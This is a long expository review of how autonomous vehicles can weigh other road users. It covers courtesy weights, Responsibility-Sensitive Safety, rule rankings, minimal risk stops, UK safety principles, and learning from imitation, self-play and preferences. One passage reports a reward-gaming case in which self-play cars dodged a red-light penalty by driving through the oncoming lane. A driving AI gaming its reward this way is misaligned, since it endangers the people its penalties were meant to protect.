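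Suryana and colleagues derived three guidelines from these answers. Safety always comes first. When strictly obeying the law would sacrifice comfort, efficiency or the environment, the AV should do what is practical, as long as this is fully safe. The AV should obey the law by default, but limited departures can be justified when a rule conflicts with something more important.

The interviews only weakly support letting AVs break this rule. The researchers asked for predictions, so views on what the AV should do came only from participants who volunteered them, and no one spoke for cyclists or oncoming drivers. According to the video's description, the lines are there for safety and no safe passing zone is visible. An empty lane may look safe only because the camera doesn't show enough of the road ahead.

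### Altruism across a road network

The same question arises when AVs choose routes. A driver who takes the fastest road slightly delays everyone else on it, and she usually ignores this added delay, known as her marginal cost. *When Altruism Meets Autonomy* (2026) uses social value orientation to weigh an AV's own delay against the delay it causes others at a congested bottleneck.

Kolarich and Mehr (2022), in *Stackelberg Routing of Autonomous Cars in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Networks*, study a planner that routes AVs for the common good while human drivers pick their own fastest routes. They measure the result by the price of anarchy, which is total travel time divided by the lowest possible total. They build on an earlier result for roads where all vehicles take up the same space and delay rises linearly with traffic. On such roads, total travel time is at most 33% above the minimum if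 everyone is selfish, and at most 21% above it if the planner routes half the vehicles. Kolarich and Mehr extend this kind of guarantee to AVs that can follow one another more closely.

Simulations of real cities suggest smaller effects. *Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers* (2026) modelled Ingolstadt, Germany, with AVs as 40% of traffic. Selfish AVs raised other vehicles' travel times by 1.7%, and adding marginal cost to their reward reduced this to 1.1%. Giving that cost too much weight kept the system from working as intended. In a simpler two-route network, *Autonomous vehicles need social awareness to find optima in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2025) found that counting an AV's effect on others helped the learning algorithms reach the best solution faster.

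### Who decides and who pays

Someone has to choose whose values the AV will follow, which Monash Lens calls a challenge in itself. In Suryana and colleagues' study, one expert wanted AVs to adapt to local customs about yielding, while another wanted them to obey the law at roundabouts even where local drivers ignore it. *Goodness behind a wheel* notes that some researchers favour a "hybrid" method that combines the public's moral intuitions with expert judgement. This method would give cyclists and pedestrians some say, but it would still need a rule for cases where the public and the experts disagree.

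The formula for social value orientation also includes only one other person, whereas a road has many. If four cars are waiting behind the AV on the narrow road, letting one oncoming driver through delays the five cars by 15 seconds in total and saves her 3. A planner that includes only her in the formula may yield, while one that adds up everyone's time will go. But adding up everyone's time has the same flaw as strict priority, since a steady stream of cars could hold up a lone driver indefinitely.

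Consent is a problem because the engineers who set the angle give away their passengers' time, whereas a driver who lets someone in chooses to lose her own. Schwarting and colleagues suggest that users could set the angle themselves, but each user would have a reason to choose a low one, since other people bear the consequences. Krügel and Uhl's survey suggests that people might be more generous, though accepting risk in a survey is different from being late for work. *Courteous Autonomous Cars* points out that an AV could be more courteous when it is empty. The operator still loses time, though, and loses more if people learn to take advantage of considerate cars.

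Learning the weights from human drivers avoids having to choose them, but it copies whatever those drivers do. *Courteous Autonomous Cars* acknowledges that this may not be what anyone wants from an AV, and that the right weight is hard to set. In that paper, the learned weight for courtesy was about 99,000 times the weight for reaching the target lane, but the two are in different units, so the ratio does not show that the drivers were extremely courteous.

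An angle has the same limitation, because its effect depends on how engineers value each person's outcome. In the example, the AV yields to the ambulance at 3 degrees only because the ambulance's wait counts as 60 seconds. If engineers counted it as 6 seconds, the AV would need an angle of about 27 degrees to yield, and at 20 degrees it would go first.

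## The case for fixed rules and cautious stopping

Supporters of fixed rules want engineers to specify in advance what an AV must and must not do, and to program it to stop when it cannot safely continue. An AV with a rule to give way to ambulances, for example, does not have to estimate how much the ambulance's wait matters.

An inspector can check a written rule against a recording of the drive, which is much harder to do with learned weights. After a crash, investigators can work out who broke a rule. Other road users can learn what to expect, because the car does the same thing every time. The car also only has to measure where the driver in the next lane is and how fast she is moving, without guessing whether she is generous, impatient or looking at her phone.

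Supporters also doubt that test driving alone can show that a car is safe. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) puts the human rate at one fatal accident per million hours of driving and assumes that society would want AVs to be a thousand times safer. Demonstrating this on the road would take about 30 billion miles, and any change to the planning software would mean starting again. Evidence on less severe crashes now accumulates faster. The British government's consultation *Automated vehicles* (2026) cites Waymo research that found 85% fewer serious-injury crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles. But at the 2017 paper's rate, human drivers would have had only about two fatal accidents over that distance, too few for a useful comparison of fatal accident rates.

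### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues worked at Mobileye, a company that develops driving technology. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, turns the legal duty to take reasonable care into mathematics. It starts from five common-sense rules:

1. Don't hit anyone from behind.
2. Don't cut in recklessly.
3. Treat right of way as something others give you, not something you can take.
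4. Be careful where you can't see well.
5. If you can avoid a crash without causing another, do so.

The model is meant to guarantee that an AV never causes a crash. It does not guarantee that the AV will never be in one, because a car boxed in on a motorway can do nothing if a neighbouring car swerves into it.

The model defines a safe distance and a required response. When a car gets closer than the safe distance to the car in front, the situation counts as dangerous. The rear car may still speed up a little during a short response time, but must then brake at no less than a set rate until the distance is safe again. A car that starts at a safe distance and always responds this way will never hit the car in front, provided that car does not reverse or brake harder than the model assumes. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) confirmed this with a computer-checked proof for cars following one another.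 The proof covers the car's decisions but not its sensors, so the guarantee does not hold if the sensors miss the car in front.

The AV checks each road user separately and obeys the strictest resulting limit, so ten road users require ten checks. The work of planning jointly with them, by contrast, grows exponentially with their number.

The model also places responsibility for a crash on the party that failed to respond properly. Suppose a pedestrian is waiting at a red light and an AV approaches on green. The AV may drive at normal speed. If she steps out while it is still at a safe distance, it must brake even though it has priority, but it is not responsible for hitting her if she steps out when it is too close to stop.

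### The safe distance at 50 km/h

For two cars travelling in the same direction, the safe distance is

*d* = *vρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v* + *aρ*)² ÷ 2*b* − *u*² ÷ 2*B*,

or zero if this comes out negative. Here *v* is the rear car's speed and *u* the front car's. The rear car's response time is *ρ*, and *a* is the most it might accelerate during that time. Afterwards it brakes at a rate of at least *b*, while *B* is the hardest braking it expects from the front car. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before braking, the third its braking distance, and the last the front car's braking distance.

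Suppose an AV is following another car and both are travelling at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) takes several values from a UN regulation: a response time of 0.75 seconds, braking of up to 6 metres per second squared for the AV, and up to 7 for the car in front. If the AV accelerates at 2 metres per second squared during the response time, it covers up to 11.0 metres before it brakes and 19.7 while braking. The car in front stops in 13.8 metres, so the AV must stay 11.0 + 19.7 − 13.8 = 16.9 metres behind it.

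Changing one assumption at a time gives very different distances.

| Assumption | Safe distance |
|---|---|
| Values above | 17 m |
| Front car might brake at 10 m/s² | 21 m |
| AV brakes at only 4 m/s² | 27 m |
| Front car might stop instantly | 31 m |
| AV takes 1.5 seconds to respond | 33 m |

These assumptions also determine how assertively the AV can change lanes. It needs a safe distance to the car ahead and must leave one for the driver behind, who responds more slowly. If she takes 1.5 seconds to respond and the other values stay the same, a 5-metre AV needs a gap of 17 + 5 + 33 = 55 metres. If both distances had to allow for the car in front stopping instantly, the gap would have to be 83 metres.

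Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that extreme caution would prevent traffic from flowing normally, and they want regulators to set the values. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) says the line these values draw between assertive and aggressive driving depends on what a particular society accepts. Regulators would therefore be deciding how much risk and delay to accept, much as engineers do when they choose the weights in a planner.

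Assumptions about people can also be wrong. In one example, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues assume that a pedestrian standing on a residential road might accelerate for half a second and then stop, covering 50 centimetres. A child chasing a ball would keep running. The fifth rule would still require the AV to avoid the child if it could, but by then there might not be room.

### What the safe distance leaves undecided

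Even in traffic moving at 10 km/h, the same values require a gap of about 17 metres. The AV could not enter a lane where cars are ten metres apart unless someone made room. It could edge towards the lane to signal that it intends to merge, if it kept a safe lateral distance. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety limits what a planner may do but does not replace it, so developers can combine it with legible motion or with predictions of how people will react. Without such a method, the AV could still face the freezing robot problem.

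On the narrow road, the model prevents a crash but not a standoff. If both cars approach at 30 km/h and can brake equally hard, each has to respond once they are about 30 metres apart. If they end up almost nose to nose, each may only stay put or back away, so something other than the model has to determine which car reverses.

Rules about priority also bring back some of the guesswork that supporters hope to avoid. *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine Tuning Vision Language Action Models* (2026) turns parts of Britain's Highway Code into automatic checks on speed, following distance and priority. One check requires the AV to give way to pedestrians who are crossing, or waiting to cross, a road it is turning into. To apply it, the software must estimate whether a pedestrian intends to cross, because a person standing at the kerb may be waiting for a friend. In *How should automated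 vehicles (AVs) interpret the rules of the road*, Ricci, Shergold and Parkhurst (2021) ask whether someone walking towards the junction who clearly intends to cross already counts as waiting.

### Ranked rules

Sometimes an AV cannot obey every rule at once. In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) describe a method that the AV company nuTonomy used to decide which rule to break. The method scores how badly a path breaks each rule, with zero meaning full compliance. The score for a speed-limit rule might be the number of seconds spent above the limit, so that a car forced to break it does so as briefly as possible.

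Developers then rank the rules. With a complete ranking, the AV compares paths on the top rule first and uses each lower rule only to break ties. If it would otherwise hit an obstacle, it may cross a double solid line into a clear lane, because avoiding a collision ranks higher than staying in its lane.

Suppose an AV comes up behind a cyclist riding at 15 km/h on a road with a solid centre line and no oncoming traffic.

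| Option | Room missing beside the cyclist | Time across the line | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow | 0 m | 0 s | 60 s |
| Pass within the lane | 0.7 m | 0 s | 0 s |
| Cross the line to pass | 0 m | 4 s | 0 s |

If the cyclist's safety comes first, the AV cannot pass within the lane. It stays behind the cyclist if lane-keeping ranks above avoiding delay, and crosses the line to pass if avoiding delay ranks higher. But if the ranking is strict and lane-keeping ranks higher, no amount of delay can justify crossing the line, even for a second. Censi and colleagues include a separate rule against getting stuck behind an obstacle and rank it above lane-keeping, so that the car does not wait forever.

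Developers can also write exceptions into a rule. The Highway Code's *Lines and lane markings on the road* allows drivers to cross a solid white line on their side, if necessary and if the road is clear, to overtake a cyclist travelling at 10 mph (16 km/h) or less. If the rule includes this exception, crossing the line scores zero, and the AV overtakes under either ranking. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) describes a system that records when an exception justified breaking a rule, so that investigators can check the decision.

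A fixed ranking may still be too rigid. In the cyclist study described earlier, Suryana and colleagues found that experts changed their priorities with the circumstances, and concluded that fixed hierarchies would be difficult to implement. Rankings can also give blame too much importance. Censi and colleagues show how to prioritize avoiding crashes that the AV causes over avoiding crashes that others cause. In their example, the AV hits an object in its own lane instead of swerving into an oncoming vehicle. If developers ranked fault above the severity of the crash, the AV would allow a serious crash caused by someone else to avoid causing a minor one.

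Strict rankings are also slow to compute, because the planner must solve a separate problem for each level. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner that instead solves one problem, with very different penalties for breaking safety, traffic, comfort and efficiency rules. The planner recalculates ten times a second and logs how far it relaxed each rule. But a large enough gain in comfort or efficiency can still outweigh a small breach of a safety rule.

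In simulations of 150 recorded traffic scenes, the planner complied with 16 safety and traffic rules almost exactly as well on average as the recorded human drivers. But its compliance was 2.3 percentage points lower on speed limits and 2.1 points lower on staying within the drivable area. The log lets engineers find such breaches but does not prevent them.

### Stopping when the car cannot continue

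When an AV has no rule for continuing safely, it can fall back on the minimal risk condition, usually a standstill. SAE International defines the term in its standard J3016. According to *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026), an AV typically reaches this state by slowing down, pulling over, stopping and turning on its hazard lights.

An AV may stop because of a mechanical fault, a sensor degraded by bad weather, or conditions outside those it was designed for. It may also stop because it is too uncertain about what it has detected or what other road users will do.

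Stopping seems safe because a stationary car cannot run into anyone. It also gives the AV or its operator time to resolve the problem. Stopping suits a system based on blame as well, because under the first rule of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a driver who hits a stopped AV from behind would usually be responsible.

Tandon and colleagues object that this reasoning assumes other people can adapt to a stopped car. By the formula above, a driver at 50 km/h who takes 1.5 seconds to respond may need 47 metres to stop. An AV that stops 40 metres beyond a blind bend therefore creates a danger, whoever is to blame. A stopped AV can also do harm without being hit, for example by blocking an ambulance.

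Supporters can reply that the problem is where the AV stops and for how long. Its planner could treat a stop like any other manoeuvre, ranking a clear shoulder above a live lane and a live lane above the entrance to a fire station. Tandon and colleagues also recommend choosing places that do not block lanes or ramps. This works only if the AV can still steer and detect its surroundings well enough to reach such a place. A car that has lost its main sensors may have to stop where it is.

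Remote assistance could shorten the stop. A person in a control centre looks at the car's camera images and answers a query from its software or suggests a path, but the car still drives itself. In teleoperation, the remote person steers and brakes. Either could free an AV that has mistaken a harmless object for an obstacle. But Tandon and colleagues warn that remote help takes time and gives emergency crews another party to coordinate with, when they may have only seconds to act. A fault that stops many cars at once also creates a queue. If only one assistant were available and each car took two minutes, the tenth car would wait 18 minutes for help.

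### Careful and competent driving

Lawmakers also have to decide how well an AV must drive around other people. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires an AV to be able to travel "safely and legally" without a driver. The government must publish safety principles designed to make authorised AVs at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and to improve road safety overall.

The government published ten draft principles for consultation on 17 June 2026. The consultation closed on 9 September, according to the lawyers Allchorne, Folan and McCabe (2026). ITS UK, a transport technology association, supports the draft in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026). The government does not appear to have published a final version by early December.

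Several of the principles concern how AVs treat other people. AVs should follow traffic law and the Highway Code, behave in ways other people understand, and signal their intentions clearly. They should take particular care around the people most at risk in a collision, and respond safely to instructions from the emergency services. They should also avoid disproportionately increasing the risk to any group, such as cyclists, even if there are fewer crashes overall.

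*Automated vehicles* explains that "careful and competent" is a higher standard than the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk or distracted. Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence wanted an even higher standard. The government replied that nobody had defined one, and that a higher standard could delay the benefits of AVs. It also rejected a numerical target because early deployments would be too small to show whether a company had met it.

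Assessors would judge behaviour instead. The agencies that test drivers and approve vehicles in Britain have adapted the framework that driving examiners use. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a stricter benchmark, based on a driver good enough to start examiner training.

A behavioural test can cover courtesy and clear communication, which a safe-distance rule cannot, but it relies more on the assessor's judgement. Ricci and colleagues point out that the Highway Code was written for people and includes duties such as driving with "reasonable consideration for other road users". The Code also distinguishes "must" rules, which are law, from "should" rules, which are advice that courts may take into account. The first draft principle covers the whole Code, including the advice.

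That principle also leaves open when an AV may depart from a rule. Britain's law commissions had earlier asked whether AVs should ever mount the pavement, exceed the speed limit or edge through a group of pedestrians. Ricci and colleagues report that responses were very mixed.

A UN regulation on automated driving would also require AVs to be at least as safe as a "competent and careful" human driver. The British government expected it to come into force in early 2027 if countries adopted it. Suryana and colleagues note that the UN's existing reference models of this driver cover emergencies, such as another car cutting in, where everyone benefits if the AV avoids a crash. These models give little guidance on ordinary conflicts, such as how long to stay behind a cyclist.

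The draft standard IEEE P3474 addresses people's expectations more directly. Tandon and colleagues describe it as a set of representative encounters, including ones where right of way is unclear, with measures of whether people can understand and predict what the AV does. Two cars that stop facing each other on a narrow road may both satisfy Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, but they could still score poorly on a test of this kind for failing to settle who goes first.

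## The case for learning to drive among people from data and simulation

A standoff on the narrow road can end when one driver reverses or the other squeezes half onto the pavement. Supporters of learning argue that nobody could write down everything people do in such moments, let alone when each response is appropriate. They want an AV to learn this from recordings of people driving, practice in simulation, or both.

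Even giving way is hard to define in code. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained a driving policy, the software that turns what a car observes into steering and braking, for the streets of Tartu, Estonia. They wanted to teach cars to yield at stop lines but had found no general way for a program to detect whether a car had yielded. A car that slows at the line may be giving way or only taking the corner carefully.

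### Copying human drivers

Imitation learning trains a policy to do what recorded drivers did. In its simplest form, behavioural cloning, the software adjusts a neural network to minimise

−Σ log *π*(*a* | *o*),

where *o* is what could be observed at a given moment, *a* is what the driver then did, and *π*(*a* | *o*) is the probability the policy gives to that action. The sum covers every moment in the recordings. Nobody has to define courtesy. If the recorded drivers give cyclists extra room on bends, the policy should learn to do so too.

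One weakness is that errors compound. Competent drivers rarely drift towards the kerb, so the recordings contain few examples of how to recover. A small mistake can therefore put the car in an unfamiliar situation, where it is more likely to make another.

Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024), in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, trained a model to imitate 30 minutes of driving from Waymo's public recordings. The model matched the recorded action 97% to 99% of the time. At ten decisions a second, an eight-second drive contains 80 decisions. If the model is right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it has only a 45% chance of getting all 80 right. On average, it would be off course for less than one of the 80 steps if it recovered from each error immediately, but for about 25 if it never recovered. When the model drove in new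 scenes, it collided in about 14% of cases and reached its destination less than half the time.

Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, found that more data reduced collisions by an imitation model that also had some further training in simulation. The model caused a collision in 25% of test scenes when trained on ten minutes of recordings and in 1.6% when trained on 52 days of recordings.

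### Confusing correlation with influence

A model can also learn what other drivers tend to do without learning how its own actions change what they do. In an invented set of 100 recorded merge attempts, the merging driver edged towards the next lane 60 times, and the driver there made room in 54 of those cases. In the other 40, the merging driver held her position, and room opened up only 4 times.

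A model that ignores the edging predicts a gap 58% of the time. An AV that relies on this prediction and waits in its lane will find a gap in only 10% of attempts. If engineers included the edging, the model would predict a 90% chance of a gap after the AV edges over. But the recorded drivers may have edged over only when the other driver already looked willing to make room. If so, an AV that edges towards everyone will find a gap less than 90% of the time.

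More recordings of the same kind would make these percentages more precise but would not separate cause from coincidence. To learn what its own movements cause, the AV has to try them on road users who can respond. Doing this with untrained software on a public road would be dangerous, so researchers use simulation.

### Practising against copies

In self-play, copies of a driving policy learn by interacting with one another in simulation. At first they move almost at random. The software then makes actions that led to higher rewards more likely. As the copies improve, each one has to deal with better drivers.

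Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues at Apple (2025) did this on a very large scale in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*. Their simulator, Gigaflow, puts up to 150 road users on a map and controls them all with one network. Each is rewarded for reaching its destinations and penalised for collisions, leaving the road, harsh manoeuvres and running red lights. The weights on these rewards and penalties vary at random, so some road users are cautious and others reckless, and each has access only to its own weights. Up to 5% occasionally fail to see other vehicles, and up to 10% sometimes brake for no reason. The policy therefore cannot rely on other road users to behave sensibly.

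One training run covered 1.6 billion kilometres, or about 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on a single machine with eight graphics processors. Although the run used no recordings of human drivers, the cars learned to take turns where lanes merge and to resolve gridlock. The researchers then ran the policy on three standard tests, each scored out of 100.

| Test | Self-play policy | Best earlier system compared |
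|---|---|---|
| CARLA (synthetic towns, average of three sets of routes) | 94.7 | 88.3 |
| nuPlan (scenes recorded in four cities) | 93.8 | 92.2 |
| Waymax (scenes recorded by Waymo) | 99.2 | 94.3 |

These results show that a policy can learn to drive competently without copying anyone, but they are much weaker evidence that it can drive among people. In nuPlan and Waymax, the other cars start where real cars were, but a standard formula then sets their speed, mainly from the gap to the vehicle ahead. Cars controlled this way don't edge forward to signal that they want to go. The policy had also trained on altered versions of CARLA's maps, and the researchers devised the Waymax score themselves, combining progress and safety.

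Self-play may not be necessary for a high score on these tests. *CaRL* (2025) used reinforcement learning without self-play and reached 93.1 on nuPlan with a thousandth of the data.

In a separate long simulation, the Gigaflow cars averaged more than 3 million kilometres between incidents. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues compared this with an American average of one police-reported crash per 829,000 kilometres. But all the other cars in that simulation were copies of the same policy, set to drive safely. The policy also received the positions of nearby vehicles directly, whereas a real car has to estimate them from its sensors.

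### Conventions that only the copies share

Self-play, in which a system trains against copies of itself, has produced superhuman players of chess and Go. Hammond and colleagues explain that in a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy guarantees a minimum result against any opponent. Driving offers no such guarantee, because the result also depends on whether both drivers follow the same convention. Cornelisse and Vinitsky note that copies have no reason to prefer one side of the road to the other. The copies may also learn to drive closer together than human reaction times would allow, since each can rely on the other to react as it would.

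Suppose copies of an AV practising on the narrow road settle on letting the northbound car go first. They never collide or get stuck, and each loses 1.5 seconds on average. Suppose local people let whoever arrives first go, which works equally well. When an AV meets a person, the two conventions agree in half the meetings. In a quarter, the AV is northbound but arrives second, and both go. In the other quarter, the AV is southbound but arrives first, and both wait. With the losses used earlier, the average loss rises to about 26 seconds each if neither adjusts.

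The Tartu policy developed a convention of this kind. Sisask and colleagues built 63 scenes in which a car on a main road and another on a side road would collide if both kept going. Copies of the policy drove both cars, and they never collided. But in 59% of the scenes the car on the main road gave way, although the side road had the stop line. When the researchers hid the stop lines from the cars, the same car yielded as before in all but one scene. The copies were evidently coordinating by something other than legal priority. An AV running this policy could pull out in front of a person on the main road who relied on her priority.

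The policy behaved just as oddly around pedestrians. It stopped for 39% of those waiting at a crosswalk. When pedestrians were already crossing, it avoided cutting in front of them in 85% of scenes, but mostly by passing behind them. The simulated pedestrians followed fixed paths and could not flinch or turn back, so nothing in training discouraged this.

Some failures came from a misaligned reward. The simulator penalised cars for crossing a line in their own lane while the light was red, so some learned to go round the line by using the oncoming lane.

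More training might fix some of this. The Tartu network was about a tenth the size of Gigaflow's, and the version used in these scenes had trained on only 57 years of simulated driving. But the stop lines carried no reward or penalty, and the copies already avoided collisions without them, so more practice probably wouldn't teach the cars to respect them.

### A penalty for departing from human driving

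Designers could add a reward for each missing convention, but Cornelisse and colleagues consider this laborious and brittle. Cornelisse and Vinitsky use recordings to steer self-play towards human conventions instead. They first clone a small amount of human driving, then train a new policy by self-play to minimise

(1 − *λ*) × self-play loss + *λ* × *D*,

where *D* = Σ *τ*(*a*) log(*τ*(*a*) ÷ *π*(*a*)).

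Here *τ*(*a*) is the probability that the clone would take action *a*, and *π*(*a*) is the probability that the new policy would. The sum covers 651 combinations of steering and acceleration. *D* is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they diverge, and *λ* sets the weight given to *D*.

Suppose two cars meet head-on on an unmarked lane, where recorded drivers steer right 95% of the time. In self-play, a policy whose copies all steer right does as well as one whose copies all steer left. A policy that steers right 95% of the time has a *D* of zero, while one that steers left 95% of the time has a *D* of 2.65. With *λ* at 0.06, the value used for the paper's main results on human-likeness, the second policy's *D* adds only 0.16 to the loss, which is enough to break the tie. The penalty is still small enough for the policy to depart from the clone's bad habits. Replaying the recorded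 drivers' estimated steering and acceleration took cars off the road more than 12% of the time, but the policy trained with the penalty went off the road only 2% to 4% of the time.

The researchers measured human-likeness by comparing each car's position, speed, steering and acceleration with those of the recorded driver. The penalty reduced the average error in position by about 60% and the error in speed by nearly two-thirds. To approximate driving among people, they let the policy control one car in recorded traffic while replaying the movements of everyone else.

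| Policy | Collisions among copies | Collisions with replayed drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Clone | 14% | 12% |
| Self-play alone | 4% | 24% |
| Self-play with the penalty | 3% | 10% |

These figures are for the 200 scenes used in training. In 10,000 new scenes, the penalty cut collisions with replayed drivers from 27% to 15%.

Two years later, a much faster simulator let Cornelisse and colleagues train for 20 billion steps instead of 140 million. Cars trained by self-play alone now caused a collision with replayed traffic in 2.1% of scenes. Adding a penalty based on 30 minutes of recordings reduced this to 0.7%, less than half the rate of the imitation model trained on 52 days of recordings. The cars also kept longer following distances, cut in less and yielded more at intersections. In the 200 most difficult scenes, cars trained with the penalty still caused collisions 2.1% to 2.8% of the time.

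The collision rate alone overstates the benefit. With 30 minutes of data, cars left the road in 1.4% of scenes, up from 0.6%, so the share of trips completed without a collision or leaving the road hardly changed, at 96.8% compared with 96.7%.

Replayed drivers are also an odd test of coordination, because they cannot react. Cars trained by self-play alone hurried, finishing in 3.8 seconds on average, compared with 6.4 for those trained with the penalty. A hurrying car reaches places where the recorded drivers had no reason to expect anyone, and they drive on regardless. Some of the improvement may therefore come from matching the recorded timing rather than from understanding other drivers better. Both teams acknowledge that replays are only a stand-in for people.

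*SPACeR* (2025) extends the same idea by using a large model of human driving to reward human-like behaviour during self-play. Cornelisse and colleagues report that this model learned from the full Waymo dataset of about 500,000 scenes, so the method loses the advantage of needing very little data.

### Two language models and an ambulance

Conventions can also clash when two AVs meet, if their developers trained them separately. To illustrate this, Hammond and colleagues tuned one copy of the language model GPT-3.5 on American rules, under which drivers move right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules, under which they move left. In each run, an ambulance approached from behind on a simulated two-lane road. A third model described the scene in words, and each tuned model chose an action, such as moving to the right lane or maintaining speed. A run counted as a failure if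 the two tuned models' choices conflicted and blocked the ambulance.

The tuned pair failed in 31 of 40 runs, while a pair of untuned models failed in 2 of 40. The difference is far too large to be due to chance. Training two agents to follow different rules can therefore destroy an agreement they had before, even when each set of rules works well on its own. The untuned models did well without discussing anything, probably because they were the same model and tended to make the same choice, as copies do in self-play.

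The test is weak evidence of how often real cars would block an ambulance. Each model picked an action from a written description, whereas two real cars would see each other start to move and could change course. Hammond and colleagues warn that the experiment leaves out complex sensors and continuous control. They also did not report results for a pair of models tuned on the same country's rules, so the tuning itself, rather than the clash between rules, may have caused some of the failures. Americans drive on the right and Indians on the left, so a company would have to make a strange mistake to put both sets of rules on one road.

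A clash is more likely between two companies' cars in the same city, which obey the same written rules but have learned different habits about who goes first at a gap. Developers could look for this before deployment by pairing policies from separate training runs, as Cornelisse and Vinitsky suggest. This would show whether a policy can coordinate with anything other than copies of itself.

### Simulated road users

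AVs need better partners to practise with than copies, replays or cars that follow a formula. The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge measures how realistic simulated road users are. Software receives 1.1 seconds of a recorded scene and simulates the next 8 seconds for up to 128 road users. The score depends on how probable the real speeds, distances and other features are, given the range of simulated behaviour.

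The Gigaflow policy scored 0.62 without having seen any human driving. Under the same scoring formula, recorded human driving scored 0.72, and software that kept everyone stationary scored 0.50. The policy's score was therefore only about halfway between those two, even though it drove well.

Researchers are trying to close this gap with few or no demonstrations. *TerraZero* (2026) trained simulated road users by self-play on maps from nearly half a million Waymo scenes and tested them on the same challenge. *Heterogeneous Self-Play for Realistic Highway Traffic Simulation* (2026) trained a policy on 22 stretches of American highway, varying the speed, density and amount of lane changing. The policy outperformed an earlier self-play method on every measure in 512 recorded scenes from a highway dataset not used in training.

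*Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) uses self-play to transfer a policy to a city where nobody has recorded demonstrations. A map can give the policy the new city's lanes and junctions, but not local driving habits, such as letting a few cars through at a bottleneck. The policy would have to carry such habits over from the old city or develop them during self-play, and they may not match the local ones.

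### Tuning with preferences

Developers can also ask people which of two manoeuvres they prefer. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, points out that the question is often which of several feasible paths is most appropriate, and that comparisons are easier to collect than other kinds of guidance. One common method, direct preference optimisation, adjusts the policy to minimise

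−log *σ*(*β* × [log(*π*(better) ÷ *π*₀(better)) − log(*π*(worse) ÷ *π*₀(worse))]),

where *π*₀ is the policy before tuning, *β* is a constant that scales the comparison, and *σ*(*x*) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−*x*)).

Suppose the original policy gives a 20% probability to passing a cyclist with plenty of room and 40% to passing closely, and people prefer the wider pass. If tuning swaps these probabilities and *β* is 1, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.22. This comparison doesn't indicate how much room is enough, so the result depends on having informative pairs.

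*VL-DPO* (2026) used a vision-language model, which interprets images and text, to generate the pairs. The model provided up to 11 comparisons per scene, while the human data provided only three and could be noisy. Tuning with the generated pairs alone reached 7.44 on a score based on human ratings. Combining them with imitation of the path people rated highest reached 8.16, slightly better than the 8.01 for imitation combined with human pairs. Preference tuning therefore worked best as an addition to imitation. The vision-language model's judgements seem good enough to raise human ratings, but a pedestrian beside the car might rate the same paths differently.

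*Learning Personalized Driving Styles via Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) adapts driving to individual preferences and adds a term that keeps the policy from losing what it learned by imitation. Personalisation suits choices such as how gently to brake on an empty road. But when the car passes a cyclist, the cyclist bears the risk of the user's preferences, which is also the drawback of letting users set their own social value orientation.

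### Whether the average driver is the right target

Copying drivers' average behaviour can produce driving that nobody wants. If half of drivers pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the average path runs straight into it. Behavioural cloning avoids this by learning a probability for each option, but it still reproduces drivers' common mistakes as well as their courtesies.

The most human-like policy is not necessarily the best driver. In Cornelisse and colleagues' tests, the imitation model scored higher for realism than self-play with the penalty (0.755 against 0.725) but caused more than twice as many collisions. These scores are not comparable with Gigaflow's, because the challenge has changed its formula. A realism score can even penalize safer driving, because, as Cusumano-Towner and colleagues point out, a simulated driver would have to crash wherever the recorded one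 did to get full marks.

People need an AV to follow their conventions about who goes first and how much room to leave, but not to copy their lapses of attention. A small penalty for departing from human driving is a reasonable compromise, because it affects the AV's driving most where self-play alone would not strongly favour one behaviour. But the penalty does not distinguish conventions from bad habits. If most recorded drivers ignore people waiting at crosswalks, and stopping earns no reward, it will pull the AV towards ignoring them too. Preventing this requires an explicit rule or reward, and Sisask and colleagues propose adding a penalty for this case.

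Both studies of the penalty took their demonstrations only from the Waymo vehicle that recorded each scene, because its movements were measured most accurately. If software was driving that vehicle some of the time, the policy was partly learning to drive like another AV.

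## Do pedestrians need more than the car's movement?

Supporters of added signals and supporters of readable movement disagree about how much a pedestrian can learn by watching a car. The evidence suggests that movement is enough for most sighted adults at most crossings. A signal can help in the second or so before a car visibly slows, but that is also when a wrong signal is most dangerous. There is much less evidence about blind pedestrians, children and cyclists.

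### How often drivers signal to pedestrians

For *Road users rarely use explicit communication when interacting in today's traffic* (2020), Lee, Madigan and colleagues watched people cross without traffic lights at six sites in Leeds, Athens and Munich. They recorded 701 encounters in which a pedestrian and a vehicle reached the same space at about the same time. No driver honked, and two flashed their headlights. In the 475 encounters where observers noted whether the driver gestured, only 19 drivers (4%) did.

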